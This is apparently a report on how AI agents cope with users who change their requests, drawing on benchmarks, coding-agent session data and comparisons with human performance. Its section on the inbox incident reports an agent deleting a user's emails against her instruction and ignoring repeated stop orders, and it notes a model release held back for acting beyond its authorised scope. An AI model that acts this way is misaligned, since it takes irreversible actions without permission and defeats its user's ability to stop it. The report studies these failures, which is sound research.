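Performance fell by about 10 to 15 points between the first and last third of a task. Agents forgetting their commitments would explain this, but later checks may also be harder, or may fail because of an earlier mistake. The number of simulated days had almost no correlation with the score (0.02), so simulating more days doesn't seem to lower performance by itself.

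In a world like this, the agent should act more like the cautious robot than the bold one. A task has about seven silent changes over 24 stages, or 0.3 per stage. If each change spoiled part of the plan and rechecking the bookings took a tenth of a stage's work, the earlier formula would give k = √(0.2 / 0.3) ≈ 0.8, which means rechecking at every stage.

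## Do these failures appear with real users?

The family trips and rental disputes in VibeLifeBench are scripted, and most of the earlier experiments also used programs in place of real users. Records of real use, which come mainly from coding, show that people constantly correct their agents but rarely change what they want. These records don't measure how much success falls after a change, so they can't confirm the size of the losses in the experiments.

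### What developers do when an agent gets it wrong

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The developers had installed an open-source tool from Entire.io, which saves each conversation alongside the code the developer keeps. By September 2026, the collection contained 229,000 user messages from more than 700 public software projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

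In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Most of this friction probably has little to do with changing goals. For Baumann and colleagues, pushback means corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. They label a message a correction if the user changes a requirement, supplies missing information or points out a misunderstanding. In one published example, a user asks the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory document), but it starts running installation commands. The user stops it and repeats the request word for word.

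A more direct measure of goal changes comes from a language model that sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. One category, "mind changer", covers users who redirect the goal partway through. This was the main pattern in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. In one mind-changer session, a user first wants to hide a command in a program and later to remove it altogether. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes many precise corrections.

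These shares are rough. The model matched human judgments in 69 of 100 test sessions, so the share for a category this small could be far off. It also labelled only the dominant pattern in each session, so a long session with one changed requirement would usually not count.

About 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the saved version of the project, and users deleted most of the rest. These figures don't show whether developers deleted code because it was wrong, because the goal had changed or because it was only an experiment. The true share of code kept is probably lower, since the collection omits sessions that users abandon entirely. The developers are also early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

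### Why people interrupt and why agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on far more Claude Code sessions. Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Yet experienced users let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of checking every step beforehand. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more corrections.

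Claude itself sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. These were the most common:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
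| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To change requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

If people interrupt 9% of turns and 5% of those interruptions change the requirements, then 0.45% of turns, or about one in 220, have an interruption that changes the requirements. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, so a long project can contain many turns. If every turn had the same independent chance, a project of 100 turns would have a 36% chance of at least one such interruption. Goal changes must be more common than this, because people can also wait for the agent to finish and then ask for something different.

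Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is uncertain, although Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study can't show how often the agent failed to ask when it should have, which HiL-Bench and Ambig-SWE tested.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in most of their sessions. The findings may differ partly because the two groups counted different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to a special question tool, and the logs contain about four such calls per 100 user messages. If Baumann and colleagues counted only these calls, they missed questions that the agent wrote at the end of a reply.

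In the SWE-chat logs, a request to leave plan mode was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although such requests made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many users evidently redirect the agent after seeing its plan and before it changes any code. Some may simply be declining the plan, but in either case they object while a correction is still easy.

### Are simulated changes like real ones?

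Simulated users change their requests far more often than real ones. In the main test by Tack and colleagues, every message after the first adds to the request or changes it. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) looked at ordinary chats with real people and found that, after the first message, about 76% of messages extended or built on the previous task, 17% made a completely new request, 4% retried or revised the earlier one and 3% asked for a variation of it. Some of the extensions probably add requirements, but outright revisions are uncommon.

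Researchers put many changes into each test conversation so that they can measure their effect, and the drop in success they find applies only to conversations with that many changes. If 7% of sessions contained changes that lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, the success rate over all sessions would fall by only 1.4 points. A user whose project keeps changing would still see the full 20-point drop.

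Simulated changes are also unusually clear. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), a benchmark built on 414 tasks, includes a revision only if it states exactly which requirement it replaces and with what, and leaves every other requirement alone. Tack and colleagues use simulated conversations in which each message contains a single change and no typos, and they acknowledge that a real user may revise one part of a request while switching to another task. The organiser of the staff meeting might write "Porto might be nicer, and can we keep it cheaper?" The agent would then have to decide whether the city has changed and what the new budget is.

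Real conversations probably also contain fewer contradictions than Zhang and colleagues planted in IntentFlux. When a developer keeps one goal and corrects the agent 20 times, the conversation fills mostly with the agent's own failed attempts. It is unknown whether these mislead an agent as much as an old requirement does.

Agents also do worse when the simulated user is modeled on real sessions. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) uses a simulated developer, based on SWE-chat, that discloses its requirements gradually. The best models solved about 50% of the tasks when given a complete request, but only 25% to 27% when they worked with this user. All models scored lower and used more steps. However, the drop mainly shows the effect of incomplete requests, since the user reveals requirements it had from the start. The user is also still a language model, not a real developer.

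### Simulated users are often too helpful

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated users stand in for people. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, and 31 simulated users then did the same tasks with the same GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, and its success rate reached 77.8% with some of them.

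The table compares people with one of the simulators, GPT-4o, by the share of their messages that had each feature.

| Feature | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more details at once, such as a name, email address and order number in the opening message. People were more likely to wait for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators often tried another approach. Zhou and colleagues identified these features by searching for words and patterns, so the rates are approximate.

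This kind of helpfulness could make the losses in the earlier experiments too small. An agent that gets the complete request at the start hardly needs the user, so an unrealistically helpful user mainly raises its score in the run where the request changes, which narrows the gap between the two scores. That would partly offset the exaggeration from packing so many changes into one conversation.

But simulators can also make tasks harder. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the language model that played the user also shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. No single correction would therefore make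 simulated results match real ones.

The automatic grading is another source of error. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and they judged a third of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Participants can be wrong too, for example if they never see that the agent has changed the wrong booking.

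Both comparisons covered customer service, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding. Their participants played customers with assigned goals, so the study shows how people provide information and react to mistakes, but not how they change their minds. A direct test would have people and simulated users make the same change to the same task, and would compare both with a run in which the agent gets the final request at the start.

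### The instruction that disappeared from an inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate a personal AI agent from their own computer. In a post reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Yue says she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a smaller test inbox.

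Yue's screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., told the agent to stop a minute later, and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue was sending these messages from her phone and had to run to her computer to stop the agent.

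The cause of the deletions is less certain. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, since a small test inbox might never have filled the context window, and Wang and colleagues' test agent also deleted emails without permission after compaction. But nobody has published the shortened history, which would show whether the instruction was missing.

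Yue left room for an explanation other than compaction. When someone suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something," according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compaction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored orders she sent after the deletions had begun. The harness may not have passed them on until the agent finished, or the agent may have received them and continued anyway. The press reports are all based on Yue's posts, so they aren't independent evidence.

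Irreversible mistakes may be rare in practice. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of almost a million tool calls from its business customers and other developers, and Claude classified 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls.

In a more recent case, an agent went beyond its instructions, but the public reports contain much less detail. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes carried on without asking the user, although it had become less likely to give up before a task was complete. The reports don't show whether unclear instructions were the cause, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls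 the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says OpenAI still planned to investigate what had gone wrong.

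## When do people still do better than agents?

The main experiments on changed requests don't appear to include people doing the same tasks. Tack and colleagues had no human comparison group, and Zhang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues don't seem to report one either. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *AppSci-Bench* that such comparisons are rare in agent benchmarks generally. Agents do worse when the user keeps changing the request, but a person might also lose track of a condition over seven messages.

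People can also be better at a task without being better at coping with changes to it. To separate the two, a study would need to test both people and agents with and without the change:

human advantage under change = (agent's loss) − (people's loss)

People can do a task better than agents without being better at handling changes to it. Suppose people planned 90 of 100 meetings correctly from a complete request and 80 from a changed one, while an agent planned 70 and 60. People would plan more meetings correctly in both cases, but the change would lower both scores by 10, so people would have no advantage in handling the change itself. Existing comparisons don't provide all four numbers. They cover related skills, such as working out an unstated goal or questioning a client, and the results vary by skill.

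### Working out a goal that nobody states

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people have beaten every game, though this doesn't mean everyone can beat every game.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs, as The Decoder explained when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In April, ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more generous. For each level the agent solves, the score is now

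level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of actions the median person needed and a is the number the agent needed. Before April, h came from the second-best person, and the maximum was 1. Later levels count for more than early ones.

If the median person solves a level in 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent earns (20 / 40)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it earns 4%. An agent can therefore get a very low total by failing most levels or by solving them slowly. A total of 63% could mean that the agent solved every level using about 26% more actions than the median person, or that it matched people on some levels and failed the rest.

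At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers read the models' reasoning alongside their moves and found three common mistakes. Models noticed what an action had changed but didn't infer a general rule, mistook the game for another one they knew, or won a level without learning how the game worked.

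GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results with two harnesses and several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. Both columns use the same model, so most of its remaining shortfall on the Standard harness comes from losing information between moves, not from an inability to infer the goal.

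OpenAI had made a similar argument in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted the history. This is a company's account of its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with that account.

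The harness with more memory is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. Compaction is also less risky here than it was in Summer Yue's inbox, because a puzzle game contains no user instruction that a summary could drop.

In the run at maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. So on this test, people's lead over the best agent disappeared within six months, at least when the agent could remember its own reasoning.

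The games are much simpler than a vague request, however. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own caution that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. In a game, the same move always has the same effect, and the player finds out when a level is complete. An agent that takes "somewhere central" to mean Frankfurt isn't told it's wrong. A booking there goes through as smoothly as one in Lisbon, so the agent could keep experimenting without learning what the organiser meant.

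### Getting requirements from a client

An agent can ask the organiser what they meant, and AppSci-Bench compares how well people and agents ask such questions. Each of its seven tasks is to build a small AI system for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices or answers bank customers. A language model plays the client, giving a broad description at first and details only when asked. Srivastava and colleagues then test the finished system on new data and measure how many of the requirements the client revealed during the conversation.

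Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They learned 83% of the requirements, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5, 60% for Kimi K3 and 59% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is the clearest evidence that people are better than agents at finding out what somebody wants, although the tasks used a simulated person rather than a real one.

The systems that people built were only slightly better. The table gives the finished systems' scores in percent. Srivastava and colleagues compared people with Opus 4.8, and the last column adds their separate results for Opus 5 in Claude Code.

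| Task | The two people | Opus 4.8, average | Opus 5, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 99, 99 | 72 | 82 |
| Summarising customer calls | 45, 74 | 64 | 70 |
| Finding policy violations | 43, 66 | 35 | 54 |
| Making slides | 43, 64 | 70 | 44 |
| Airline customer service | 56, 68 | 61 | 66 |
| Answering questions about sales data | 51, 70 | 65 | 74 |
| Bank customer service | 9, 21 | 9 | 24 |
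| Average | 58 | 54 | 59 |

Opus 4.8 scored below the stronger person on six of the seven tasks and above the weaker person on four. The first comparison favours people, because it sets the better of two human attempts against the agent's average. But that average covers only builds that succeeded, which favours the agent.

For each test case, Srivastava and colleagues took Opus 5's lowest result from three separately built systems, so the model's ordinary average can't be lower than the figure they report. Even so, that figure is slightly above the people's average of 58%. Such a small difference proves little with only two people per task, but it gives no reason to think that people still build better systems than the newest model in the study.

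The people could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, so the experiment compares Opus 4.8 working alone with Opus 4.8 working with a person. People contributed most when checking invoices, where both reached 99% and the quality of the agent's systems varied widely. Some of the human lead might come from Claude Code, since Opus 4.8 had to use a different harness when it worked alone.

Oddly, people learned many more requirements than the agents did but gained little from them. One possible reason is that the agents found some of the missing details in the client's databases and documents. Another is that knowing a requirement is not enough to build a system that meets it. Across all the models, builds scored higher when the model had learned more of the requirements, with a correlation of 0.34. Among models of similar strength, the correlation was 0.29 for the strong ones and slightly negative for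 the others. Stronger models both learn more and build better, which accounts for most of the overall correlation.

Older research found a much larger difference in how often people and models ask questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human–LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) reported that language models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and 16 times less likely to make a follow-up request. The models in those conversations are several generations old, and they were chatting rather than carrying out long tasks.

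### Working from less information

People often do their jobs from a one-line request that would leave an outsider guessing. In a 2025 side experiment, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on shortened requests from GDPval, a set of tasks that professionals based on their own work. The shortened requests were less than half the original length and left out details such as where to find information in the attached files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them than on the full requests.

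This shows that the model depended on those details, but it doesn't show that people would have managed without them. The professionals whose work was used for comparison had also written the tasks, so they knew the background even if the request left it out. A newcomer to the profession might have struggled with the short version as much as GPT-5 did.

METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* contains better evidence of a human advantage. METR rated its tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes during the task, mistakes that can't be undone and scoring rules that aren't stated in the request. Agents succeeded less often on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. METR measured length by how long the tasks take people, so it already includes anything that slows people down. Messiness therefore seems to have hurt the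 agents more than it hurt people.

Messy tasks might be harder for agents for some other reason, and the models in the analysis date from early 2025 or earlier. METR also found that agents were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. If people had an advantage that agents couldn't learn to match, progress on the messier tasks should have been slower.

In software, Kim and colleagues later found that agents' performance dropped fairly little when requests were as brief as the ones developers really write. But no developers attempted the same tasks, so we don't know how much their performance would have dropped.

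### Phone calls to businesses

An agent that makes a phone call has to respond to whatever the other person says. Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, calls US businesses to book appointments, check stock or get quotes. Meta has tested a "human concierge" that lets Muse hand a request to a trained contractor, who makes the call instead. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, cites a Reuters report on internal Meta posts, in one of which a vice-president said that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time and that the AI alone succeeded less often. The report doesn't give the AI's success rate, how many calls Meta compared or whether the calls were equally difficult.

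Some of the difference may come from how companies treat AI callers rather than how well Muse handles a conversation. One employee wrote that an insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised an AI caller. A human caller has an advantage there even if the AI understands the request perfectly. But employees also worried that human contractors might see private information, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call.

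Google gave more precise figures in 2019 for Duplex, an earlier system that made restaurant reservations and other appointments by phone. About a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and a person had to step in on 15% of the rest, so the system handled roughly 64% of all calls without help (0.75 × 0.85). Duplex predates today's language models, so its results are a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

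### Noticing that a rule has changed

On a standard psychological test of adapting to change, most models did better than people. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 120 people and five models 64 rounds of card sorting. In each round, the player matches an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number of symbols. The player isn't told which of the three counts, only whether each answer is "correct" or "incorrect". After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changes without notice.

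GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more correct matches than people and needed fewer rounds to learn the first rule. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. All five models are now old, so recent progress can't explain the result.

The four stronger models made more errors by following the old rule than by choosing at random, while people made more random errors. A nearly perfect player would show the same pattern as the models, so it doesn't by itself show that they cling to outdated rules. After each change, the player has to get one answer wrong with the old rule to discover that it no longer works. Two other rules are then possible, and the player will try the wrong one first about half the time. Each change therefore produces an average of one error from the old rule and about half an error of another kind. People's random errors probably come from lapses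 of memory or attention.

The models had an advantage in memory because every prompt listed all the earlier choices and their results, while people had to remember the result of each round after seeing it. The human participants were mostly students, with an average age of 19, and the session took about half an hour.

The result seems to conflict with Ye's set-shifting test for agents, where models often kept calling tools that had stopped working. But the card-sorting instructions warned players that the rule could change, while agents planning a meeting get no warning that the participant list may grow. A rule change in card sorting also doesn't require undoing earlier moves, whereas a change of city affects bookings the agent has already made.

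The models' lead also might disappear in a more realistic version of the task. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a psychological experiment may test something different once researchers turn it into text, because people normally have to read a screen and respond before a deadline. When four models attempted ten other experiments in a web browser, many sessions never reached the end. This matters less for an agent that works mainly with text and has no deadline of a few seconds.

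### Choosing what to aim for

Sometimes the organiser hasn't decided what the meeting should achieve and wants help with that too. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared how 175 people and five models chose their own goals in a game about brewing potions.

In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions to make and then guessed its recipe. Some recipes had two ingredients and others four, and some of the longer ones built on shorter ones. The player learned only whether the potion had worked. At the end, the player took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones whose recipes followed from the others.

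GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the main part of the game but did worse on the test. They came closer than people did to finding one easy recipe and repeating it, a strategy that would succeed in nearly every round but teach a player only one of the six potions. People tended to learn recipes one after another and then practise them in turn. They got 40% of their potions right during the game and 64% of the six familiar ones on the test.

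Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, succeeding more often than people during the game and scoring nearly perfectly on the familiar potions in the test, so language models don't always settle for an easy goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than people throughout. Letting the models reason before each choice narrowed the gap between the game and the test for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but didn't make their choices much more like people's.

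It's debatable whether repeating an easy potion is a mistake. Nobody told the players, human or model, to learn every recipe or rewarded them for doing so. Players who explored had an advantage on the surprise test, and most people happened to explore. Molinaro and colleagues write that matching human choices isn't always desirable.

The result still matters to anyone who lets an agent choose its own goals. If asked to make the staff meeting "worthwhile", an agent with GPT-5's habits might choose an easy goal, such as keeping every session on time, when the organiser would have valued a harder one. However, this extrapolates from a small game, and none of these models is current.

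### Where a human advantage could come from

The most obvious advantage people have over agents is a shared background with whoever makes the request, but only insiders have it. The organiser's assistant knows that most of the staff work in Lisbon, so "somewhere central" isn't ambiguous to them. METR's testers don't have this kind of background. It also can't explain the difference in AppSci-Bench, where people learned more of the requirements than agents did, even though neither knew the client's business beforehand.

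A related advantage is that people remember their organisation's past. A human assistant who planned last year's meeting remembers that the hotel was too far from the station, while an agent has this information only if the harness supplies it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model can gain from a better record of its own earlier reasoning. A record of a company's past decisions might not help as much, because it would also contain outdated facts, which agents often handle badly.

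People's readiness to ask questions is the advantage with the most direct support, from AppSci-Bench and the older figures by Shaikh and colleagues. Training can improve models' questions, so this advantage may not last. Asking more is useful only if the answers improve the work, and the AppSci-Bench scores give little evidence that they do.

People have also long seemed better at learning from a few attempts. ARC-AGI-3 looked like strong evidence for this in March 2026, but Astra now needs fewer actions on it than the median person. The card-sorting results had already suggested the opposite in 2025. In simple environments with clear feedback, people no longer have this advantage over the best agents. They could still have it in work where feedback is slow or vague, but nobody has compared people and agents there.

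One weakness people have when a goal changes is fixation, the tendency to keep using a method that worked before. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with three jars. Once they had learned a complicated method, many kept using it on later puzzles that had a much simpler solution. Similarly, a travel planner who has booked Lisbon five years in a row might be slow to rethink how to organise a meeting in Porto.

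People can also lose their place when they are interrupted. Someone who gets a message about Porto while comparing hotel prices may forget which hotels they had ruled out and need several minutes to resume. An agent can return to the comparison at once because its record stays intact, unless the harness compacts it. The agent then has difficulty deciding which of those prices still matter.
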